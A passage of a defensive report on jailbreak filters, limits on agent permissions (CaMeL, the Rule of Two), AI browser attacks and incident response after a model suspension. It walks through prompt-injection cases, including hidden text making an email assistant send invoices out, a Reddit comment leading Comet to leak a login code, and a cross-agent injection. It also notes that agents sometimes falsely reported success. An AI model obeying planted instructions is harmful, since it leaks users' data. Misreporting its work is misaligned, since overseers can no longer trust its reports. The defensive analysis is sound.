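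Nasr and colleagues showed that such filters do little against adaptive attackers. The filters can still be worthwhile for a small company because its chatbot will probably receive many more copied jailbreaks than original ones.

Training a filter is also practical. Piet and colleagues built theirs from an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, using one specialised processor. Even without weekly retraining, it caught 98.0% of jailbreaks at the same 1% false positive rate. A smaller model did nearly as well when it was retrained each week on human labels, but caught only 94.6% when it was retrained on its own labels. A company that uses a smaller filter to save money may therefore have to spend more on people to label messages.

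Piet and colleagues' data and Peng and colleagues' test code are public. The attacks in them are now years old, so a company should add examples from its own logs. Anthropic's newest design includes an internal check that takes little compute. A company could copy it if it runs an open-weight model, but not if it builds on a closed one, because the supplier doesn't give it access to the model's internal activity.

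Small operators have one advantage, which is that they can check every alarm. If the garden-supply chatbot receives 2,000 messages a day and its filter wrongly flags 1% of them, an employee has about 20 false alarms to read each day, which takes perhaps half an hour. Rapid response depends on someone noticing the first working jailbreak, and the company would then have someone who does.

The company can also use a wide safety margin. Its customers ask about plants, tools and deliveries, so it can refuse almost everything else and lose very little business. The difficult questions will be about subjects such as pesticides and fertiliser, which gardeners have good reason to ask about but which can also be dangerous. To stop customers from persuading the chatbot to give refunds, the company would have to write its own short list of permitted and forbidden answers, have a language model generate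 examples, and train a filter on them.

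## Limiting what an attacked agent can do

Filters and patches lower the chance that an attack succeeds. When a system reads email or web pages and can act on them, its operator can also limit the damage from attacks that get through. This is especially useful after a hurried release, because some limits take only an afternoon to set up.

### Why filters can't solve prompt injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, argued for such limits in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of its technical directors, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, a flaw that has affected websites for almost 30 years. A website with this flaw builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a form. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can make the database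 reveal or change its contents.

Developers can fix SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text. Training can make the model more likely to ignore instructions in the email, but nothing guarantees that it will.

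David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into using powers the outsider lacks. He warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly, and against products whose sellers claim to "stop" prompt injection. He recommends ordinary software that restricts the system's actions whatever the model outputs. As a rule of thumb, a model that is reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. For example, a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search the company's files, because the company wouldn't let the stranger search them.

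This argument rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that attacks must succeed often. In the Gray Swan results described earlier, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded only 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. A rough formula shows why limits still matter:

expected harm = attempts × chance that each one works × harm per success

Better training and filters lower the chance that each malicious email works, but an attacker can compensate by sending more of them. If one in 10,000 works and he sends a million, he hijacks about 100 assistants. But each assistant's permissions limit the harm he can do with it.

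### One email under six designs

Suppose an assistant has full access to a woman's mailbox, and she asks it to summarise a message from an unfamiliar supplier. The message announces a change of delivery date, but it also contains a line of white text on a white background telling the assistant to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. If the assistant follows that instruction, it finds the invoices, sends them and then summarises the delivery change, so she sees nothing unusual.

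Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs that would change this outcome to different degrees. Their principle is that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They accept that an agent restricted this way can no longer do every task.

| Design | How it works | Result for her request |
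|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | It can open the message for her but can't summarise it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | The plan contains no sending, so the invoices stay put |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each message and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | It can tell her whether the message is about a delivery, but a free-form summary would break the restriction |
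| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without seeing the message, and another reads the message without having tools | The model that reads the planted line can't send anything |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, which ordinary software runs | The program contains no sending, so the invoices stay put |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's own words before it writes the answer | No protection, because the attack is in the message |

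Context minimisation protects against attacks by the user. If a customer tries to talk a shop's chatbot into a large discount, the system turns the customer's question into a database search, deletes the original wording, and writes its answer from the search results alone.

In any design that produces a summary, the planted line can still distort it. The risk grows if she asks the assistant to reply to the supplier, because the plan must then include sending an email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that hidden instructions could make an assistant look up more private information and put it in the reply as invisible characters. Under the dual-LLM design, the model that drafts the reply can leak only what it has received, so the operator should give it as little information as possible.

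### How CaMeL controls actions and data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, develops the "code, then execute" design furthest. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes two kinds of protection in it. Using two models protects the choice of actions, and labels called capabilities protect the data that goes into them. The system works as follows:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
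2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores whatever the tools return in variables that the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs to make sense of untrusted text, it passes the text to a quarantined model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may see it. Anything computed from that value inherits the labels.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's policy and blocks whatever the policy forbids.

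For the supplier's email, a simplified program would be:

```
message = read_email("latest")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", message)
show_user(summary)
```

The planted line reaches only the quarantined model. Suppose instead that she asks the assistant to send the invoices to the address given in the message. The program now has to email them to an address the attacker chose. The labels show that the address came from a stranger and that the invoices are private, so a policy can stop the email. By default, CaMeL rejects any tool call that depends on untrusted data (Tallam and Miller, 2025, *Operationalizing CaMeL*). The invoices go out only if the operator has switched the policies off or written one that allows the email.

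*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines control-flow integrity as keeping an agent's actions within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. An email can affect which branch of the plan the program follows, but can't add a new one.

Tallam and Miller also point out several gaps in CaMeL. It trusts the user's request, including anything she has pasted into it from a website. It doesn't check what it shows her, so the summary might tell her to forward the invoices, and she might do it. A program can also reveal a secret indirectly, for example by fetching a web page a number of times equal to a secret number. Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for every tool, which is a lot of work for a company with hundreds of them.

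### What the protection costs

In tests by developers of competing designs, CaMeL stopped every attack but made the agents much less useful. *AgentSys* (2026) tested it with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues also used. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 30.66% to zero, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 63.54% to 29.97%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59.

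A well-configured CaMeL may do better than these results. Tallam and Miller say that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks in the original work. The choice of model probably matters a lot, because the planning model has to write a working program without seeing the data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found some support for this in October 2026. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks shared among several agents, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points.

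Most of the lost tasks needed an action that the agent could identify only after reading some data. The same property that stops attackers also stops CaMeL from carrying out requests such as "Do whatever my accountant asks in her last email". Benchmarks with few such tasks will understate the loss. *AgentDyn* (2026), which uses more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo, found that GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with each of the defences tested than with none.

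### An attack that crosses between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues also broke a system in which every agent ran CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The coordinator got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

The planning models of the first two agents never received this instruction. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. That agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added the email to its program. The team had switched off CaMeL's data policies for this test, but a policy might not have helped, since the text had lost the labels showing where it came from.

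The team proves that if agents can freely pass results to one another, any system with two or more agents and one untrusted source has this weakness for some user request. Its solution, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted values separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The table shows how often 949 planted attacks succeeded on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

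| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without added protection, but the team warns that stronger adaptive attacks might work. Multi-CaMeL's record of zero successful attacks is more convincing because its software blocks the route that all the remaining attacks had used. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average.

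The guarantee still depends on the interpreter being correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which proposes a rival design with a formally verified interpreter, identifies cases where CaMeL's labels are wrong. For example, a program might set "paid" to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an email confirms payment. If the email doesn't, the value stays "no", and CaMeL may label it as trusted even though it depended on the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this fault.

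### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test, which a developer can apply without building an interpreter. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input
- **B:** it can reach private data or sensitive systems
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world

An agent that needs to read untrusted messages, access private data and send messages to outsiders should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The assistant with full access to the mailbox can do all three, and its operator can remove any one of these abilities. If it can read only messages from trusted senders, it never sees the supplier's email. If it has no access to private data, it can still summarise the email, but the account it works in contains no invoices to steal. If its sending is restricted,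 it can read everything but can send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

The rule is quick to apply, but Meta presents it as a design principle and gives no test results. Each version also leaves gaps. An attacker may take over a trusted sender's account. An assistant that can send only to recipients inside the company can't leak data directly, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that it could still ask an employee to approve something dangerous.

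### AI browsers

An AI browser's agent has all three properties almost by definition, because it reads arbitrary web pages, uses accounts the user has logged in to, and can click or type anything the user could.

In August 2025, Brave, which makes a competing browser, described an attack on Perplexity's Comet. When a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, instructions hidden in a comment made it find the user's email address, fetch a one-time login code from their Gmail and post both on Reddit.

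Brave had reported the flaw to Perplexity in July. Perplexity released a fix within days, but Brave found it incomplete. A later fix appeared to work, but further tests after publication showed that it was also incomplete. In October, Brave reported that Comet also followed instructions in barely visible text within screenshots. Fixing how a browser handles text from one source can leave it vulnerable to text from another.

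OpenAI released its Atlas browser that same month. Fortune (2025) reported that users had already demonstrated attacks, including one that hid "copy to clipboard" commands in a page's buttons. Atlas offered a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts, which removes B in Meta's rule. It also offered a "Watch Mode" that keeps users aware of what the agent does on sensitive sites.

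OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the browser's agent. The attacking model tries each idea in a simulator, which shows it the agent's full reasoning and actions, and then improves the attack. Outsiders don't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before they do.

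One attack began with a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks like this and released it to all Atlas users. The company published no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

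OpenAI has continued this approach with GPT-Red, the attacking model it used to train GPT-5.6. But it also advises businesses to limit what agents can do. Its August 2026 guide, *Agent security in the enterprise*, explains that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent may take. It tells security teams to check whom an agent is acting for and keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

Stronger designs are hard to use in a browser because the agent normally looks at the screen before each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The researchers tested the design with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 109 tasks that the model could do without the restrictions, taken from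 OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. It completed only 28% of them on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts, though a real user would need some way to tell which attempt had worked.

The attacker can't add new actions but can still mislead the agent about which planned action to take. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Many plans include closing any cookie notice, so an advertisement that looks like one can get the agent to click it and open the attacker's site. The team tried checking the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm what was on the screen, but its own attacks got past both defenses. Data policies like CaMeL's are hard to apply here because a click at a given position can do anything from closing a notice to deleting a file.

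### Asking the user first

Asking the user before each important action would usually stop the attack on the woman's mailbox. She asked for a summary, so a request to send invoices to a stranger would immediately look wrong. A confirmation request could also have stopped the resignation letter. OpenAI says Atlas is designed to ask before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase, but doesn't say whether it asked in that attack.

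Approval works less well when the attack changes an action the user expects. A user who asked for a reply to a supplier would expect to approve an email and might not notice hidden characters or a changed account number. Reviewing a draft is also much harder through a voice assistant than on a large screen, and many users couldn't judge a technical command. The software should show the actual recipient and text, because a hijacked agent could describe them falsely.

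Frequent requests also make people careless. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 is malicious, or about one every 20 days. If the user has come to read only a fifth of the requests properly, four out of five malicious ones get through. If the agent asked only before emailing someone new, perhaps twice a day, she might read them all.

These numbers are invented, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users may approve unsafe actions, and Meta lists blind confirmation as a way its own rule can fail. Tallam and Miller suggest allowing low-risk reading automatically, asking for a quick confirmation of changes within the user's own files, and requiring stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. If the agent follows a fixed plan, the user could instead approve the whole plan once, before the agent has read anything that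 might mislead it.

### What an operator can do in an afternoon

An operator can apply some of these limits immediately, while others require rebuilding the system. The times below are rough estimates for a small company with one developer.

| Change | Time | Effect on the supplier's attack | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the tools for sending and deleting | An hour or two | The assistant can't email the invoices | She must send and delete emails herself |
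| Save replies as drafts | An afternoon | She can check the recipient first | A little time per email |
| Allow only known recipients | An afternoon | The invoices can't go to an unknown address | Automatic replies to new contacts |
| Block links and images from untrusted text | An afternoon | Closes another route for leaking data | Some useful links and pictures |
| Fix the plan before reading | Weeks | The planted line can't add actions | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
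| Install CaMeL with policies for each tool | Months | Also controls where data can go | More failed tasks and slower answers |

The operator has to make these changes in the software or the account's permissions, not in the system prompt. Owners of OpenClaw can make similar changes themselves.

The longer projects take time partly because every tool needs work. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the exact format of each tool's output because the planning model writes its program before the tools return any output. The operator also has to decide who may receive which data, and many companies have never written this down.

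Once the limits are in place, failed actions are a useful warning. David C recommends recording them, because an attacker usually has to refine his method. If an email assistant suddenly tries to use a sending tool it no longer has, it has probably read something malicious.

### Why harmful advice still gets through

None of these limits stops a chatbot from giving harmful advice. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot to get instructions for a weapon needs only the answer, which the chatbot can give without tools. CaMeL doesn't protect against this because it treats the user's request as trusted. Meta says its rule doesn't cover help given to attackers. Even with no tools or private data, the garden-supply chatbot would satisfy the rule and could still tell a customer to mix two pesticides that produce a toxic gas. The company would still need refusal training and classifiers to prevent that.

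False information planted by outsiders can get through in the same way. The supplier's hidden line could tell the assistant to include a new bank account number in its summary. The assistant would take no forbidden action, but the woman might pay the next invoice into the attacker's account.

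## Triage, withdrawal and return to service

Filters, patches and permission limits take time to set up, so an operator that learns of a breach has to decide immediately whether to keep the system on in the meantime. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It had substantial safeguards, with refusal training, several classifiers, monitoring and staff assigned to respond, and outside experts had attacked it before release. The case shows how a company with ample resources carries out a repair under pressure, while a hurried operator faces the same decisions with far fewer resources.

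### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, the less restricted version for selected partners. According to CNAS, US officials received reports within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic mentions only Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to get the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

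At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. CNAS says the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. *Fables return and fallout* quotes a letter from that day in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said weeks of negotiations had produced "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

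In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had found the model too restrictive even before the suspension.

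A persistent attacker can still succeed against a 99% block rate. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give the attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, repeated attempts would gain little. The 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported.

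Anthropic says CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also says CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim that in its post.

The patch probably took only a small part of the 19 days, judging by Anthropic's earlier figures for retraining and deploying a classifier. Most of the rest presumably went into reviewing the evidence and negotiating.

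### The dispute over severity

The government described the finding as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS says the government issued the order after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards, so a way past them might expose much more than the first demonstration had. Anthropic itself said that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

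Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objects that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was behind the order. It said the technique in the report essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, which people who defend software do every day. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the prompt was literally "fix this code". If so, a safeguard that blocks the technique also blocks ordinary defensive work.

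Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in this conclusion, since its most capable public model was offline. Techzine agrees that the bypass was minor at most, but admits it knows very little about the specifics.

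The comparison also leaves part of the government's concern unanswered. It shows that Amazon's examples needed no special ability, but it doesn't show what the same technique would have produced on harder code. If the technique could have led Fable 5 to flaws that no other model can find, it wouldn't matter that weaker models found the easy ones. Anthropic's account doesn't describe any test of this.

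The exploit code is awkward for Anthropic too. Its 12 June statement mentioned only the discovery of minor, already known flaws, and Anthropic first mentioned the code in its 30 June account. In July, it listed exploit development among the activities that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block. So the safeguards seem to have failed at least once, even if an attacker could have got the same code elsewhere.

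The evidence favours Anthropic's view of how much harm the demonstrated results could do. It doesn't settle how dangerous the technique could have become, which the two sides had no agreed way of measuring.

### Scoring a jailbreak

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of such a measure, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

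| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from the recipe to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works almost at once |
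| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the recipe | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeping it secret | Already public |

Capability gain depends on whether the model's answers would help an expert hacker, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak that produces many answers, only a few of them correct, scores lower on capability gain because the attacker still needs the expertise to identify the correct ones.

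The four scores add up to a provisional level of none or informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic's examples, as Mitchell describes them, include a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (CJS-4) and one that produces a harmless SQL injection example found in common tutorials (CJS-0).

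If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, about a tenth of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered the flaw in late 2021, and hackers could use it to do almost anything. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because attackers can already find the flaw with any security scanner.

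Assessors can raise the provisional level but never lower it. They can raise it if a single result is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable. They can also raise it if no repair is possible soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with another open problem. Anthropic doesn't explain why the level can't go down. One benefit is that a developer can't use its discretion to reduce a total it dislikes for its own model.

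A developer can still choose low initial scores, and a zero for capability gain ends the process. The Fable 5 dispute would have depended on that score. The Amazon finding is CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models settles the matter, but the level would be higher if the technique also worked on much harder code. With the scale, both sides would have known which test to run, but they would still have needed a tester they both trusted.

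### Other scales and their limits

CNAS proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. They cover all kinds of dangerous content, whereas Anthropic's scale covers only computer security.

| CNAS axis | What it measures | Closest axis in Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one request, many in a field, or many across fields | Breadth |
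| Depth | Whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or long agentic tasks | None, though ease of weaponization overlaps |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the resulting content is | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce it | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute had a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours but took days to extend it to agentic work. Anthropic's four scores would capture that difference only indirectly, so it would be useful to assess a jailbreak's depth as well.

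CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency, rather than the developer, to receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and judge the risk. The response would depend on the severity, ranging from a patch to broader corrections and identity checks, and finally to cutting off public access. CNAS sets no scores or thresholds, so officials could disagree about which response a jailbreak calls for.

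Later in 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari says it aims to provide a common way to measure attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware, it closely resembles Anthropic's draft, though nobody has confirmed that one grew out of the other. The forum's framework rates capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from 0 to 3, then combines them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how far the other three can raise or lower the rating. The forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then. It also stressed that a zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and that ordinary security practices should handle such cases.

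Software security has used a similar score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber welcomes a common language for jailbreaks but warns against using scores alone to decide what to fix first. CVSS scores measure how bad a flaw could be. They leave out whether anyone is exploiting it, whether attackers can reach the affected system and what that system does. For this reason, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on them.

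The same applies to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber points out that one technique poses very different risks in a customer-service chatbot and in a model that controls live infrastructure. It also favours having an independent body maintain the scale, since companies would otherwise be grading flaws in their own products. It suggests OWASP, a software security organisation developing a broader scoring system for AI. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that project, so he has an interest in the suggestion too.

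These scales measure how much a jailbreak helps hackers, so they are of limited use to a small company. If customers learn how to make the garden-supply chatbot promise refunds, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 no matter how much money the company loses. Its staff would do better to ask what the attacker got, who is harmed, what else the system can access, whether the method is public and whether anyone is using it now.

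### An order of work

The sequence and deadlines below are professional judgement. The evidence for the individual steps varies a lot.

| When | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Save the attack and the logs | Tests of rapid response, which starts from a saved example |
| First day | Reproduce the attack and judge its severity | Disputed claims about Fable 5; the scales are drafts |
| First day | Restrict or switch off the affected function | Tay, Bing Chat and Grok |
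| First week | Patch the system | Tests of rapid response |
| First week | Retest with variants | Failed first fixes for Log4Shell and the Comet browser |
| First month | Watch for new versions of the attack | Measurements of filters going out of date |
| First month | Restore the function in stages | Anthropic's practice, with no comparison against returning all at once |

#### The first day

The team should save the full conversation, the system prompt, the model version and any tool calls before it changes anything, because the attack may not work on the altered system. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and admits that this policy causes real problems with customers. An operator with minimal safeguards may have no logs, in which case it should ask whoever reported the attack for an exact copy and start logging immediately. Only the people doing the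 repair should have access to the new logs, since they will contain customers' private messages.

An agent's description of its own actions is no substitute for logs, since the OpenClaw agents described earlier sometimes reported success falsely.

Next, someone should repeat the attack on a private copy of the system, with any real tools disconnected. One failed attempt doesn't prove the report wrong. An attack that works a fifth of the time will fail on a single attempt 80% of the time, but it will fail ten times in a row only about 11% of the time. The team should also check which model produced the answer, because a system like Fable 5 may pass a blocked request to a weaker model.

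The team can then search the logs for other people using the same method. The results are often a better guide to urgency than a severity score.

If the attack is real, the operator should apply the smallest restriction that reliably blocks it. Microsoft's cap on the length of Bing Chat conversations came close to this, whereas X's paywall for Grok restricted who could use the function but not what it could do. For an agent, the quickest step is usually to remove the tool the attacker used. If the team can't identify the affected function within a few hours, it is probably safest to switch off the whole system, though the exact deadline is a matter of judgement.

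A company that builds on someone else's model should also report the problem to the supplier, since often only the supplier can retrain the model. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers need effective ways for outside researchers to report jailbreaks. A small company can start by publishing an email address and checking the inbox every day.

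#### The first week

To patch the system, the operator can use the rapid-response method described earlier to train a filter on variants of the saved attack. If the attack caused the system to take a forbidden action, restricting its permissions will usually be more reliable than a filter.

The first repair is often incomplete, even in ordinary software. In December 2021, as companies rushed to fix Log4Shell, ITPro's *Log4Shell* described version 2.15.0 of Log4j as the best protection so far. By January, Carnegie Mellon University's *Apache Log4j (Java) Remote Code Execution 0-Day Flaw, Log4Shell* (2021) listed that version among those still needing urgent repair, so a company that had installed only the first fix would still have been exposed. Version 2.16.0 had a further flaw that could let attackers crash a system. IBM says that only versions from 2.17.1 onward are free of Log4Shell and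 related flaws.

The team should keep some of the attack variants out of training and use them for the retest. If 300 held-out variants all fail, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of variants like these would succeed. If only 30 are tested and all fail, the upper limit is nearly 10%. These limits apply only to attacks similar to the variants. Adaptive attackers have broken many defences that looked nearly perfect against fixed lists of attacks, so someone who didn't write the patch should also spend at least a day trying to get around it. The one-day minimum is a judgement.

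The retest should also include several hundred ordinary messages from before the breach, to measure how often the fix interrupts harmless work. Anthropic accepted that its new classifier would interrupt more harmless coding. A small team that doesn't measure these interruptions may first learn about them from customers.

#### The first month

After the patch, someone should regularly read the blocked messages, look for reworded versions of the attack and check the places where people share jailbreaks. The team should also retest the system whenever the supplier updates the model, because a newer version can be less secure, as DeepSeek's V3.1 was.

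Anthropic restored its models in stages. Selected US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, then Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services, and access through the large cloud providers followed. The government's approvals partly determined this order.

A later programme shows more clearly how an operator can restore a blocked function to some users before others. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for verified security professionals in October. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the lowest tier, meant for defensive work, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With the next tier, for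 authorised attack testing, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

At that second tier, the classifiers stopped nothing in the test, so protection against this kind of misuse depends on vetting customers and monitoring their activity. Anthropic still blocks certain actions at that tier as they happen, such as deploying ransomware. Its review of applications for the tier can take weeks, but applicants get the lowest tier while they wait.

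A small company can restore functions one at a time in the same way, starting with those that could do the least harm. It would learn much less from gradually increasing the share of customers who have a repaired function. Suppose the garden-supply company restores the function for 5% of its 2,000 daily messages, and one message in 10,000 is an attack. It would see an attack only once every 100 days on average, so a first week without incident would be almost no evidence that the patch works. A gradual return does limit the damage if the patch fails, and it can reveal false positives quickly.

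### Withdrawing a system or repairing it in use

Withdrawal works even if nobody understands the attack yet, and it stops copied and reworded versions as well as the original. These are strong reasons to withdraw when the harm is severe, irreversible, or falls on people who never chose to use the system. The harm from Grok's images of real people met all three conditions, and the victims couldn't undo the images' publication. X still left the feature running for paying customers.

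Anthropic made the opposite case for Fable 5, arguing that a narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It said every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so applying that standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company was defending its own product, but nearly every test in this report supports its claim that safeguards are vulnerable, and an operator that withdrew its system after every successful jailbreak would rarely have it running.

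Attackers can also switch to another model. The nonprofit FAR.AI reports in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the same search never succeeded against Fable 5 after its return. Taking the better-defended model offline does little to stop attackers who can get what they need from a less defended one, unless the withdrawn model can do something the others can't, which is what the government feared.

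Withdrawing a system also takes it away from defenders. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. The suspension covered only the newest of those models, so it is unclear how much of this work it delayed.

A simple calculation can help when the harm is mainly financial. Suppose the open breach causes harm *h* per day, the system provides benefits *b* per day, the repair takes τ days, and switching the system off has a one-time cost *F*, such as customers who never come back. Withdrawal is better than leaving the system unchanged if

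(*h* − *b*) × τ > *F*

Suppose the garden-supply chatbot saves the company $300 a day, switching it off would cost $1,000 in lost customers, and a repair takes five days. Each refund an attacker gets from it costs $50. At four refunds a day, the daily harm is $200, and the company should keep the chatbot running. If someone posts the method on a forum and the number rises to 40 a day, the daily harm is $2,000, and leaving the chatbot on for the five days would cost $7,500 more than switching it off. When the daily harm *h* is greater than the daily benefit *b*, a longer repair strengthens the case for withdrawal, though it is sometimes offered as a reason to keep a system running.

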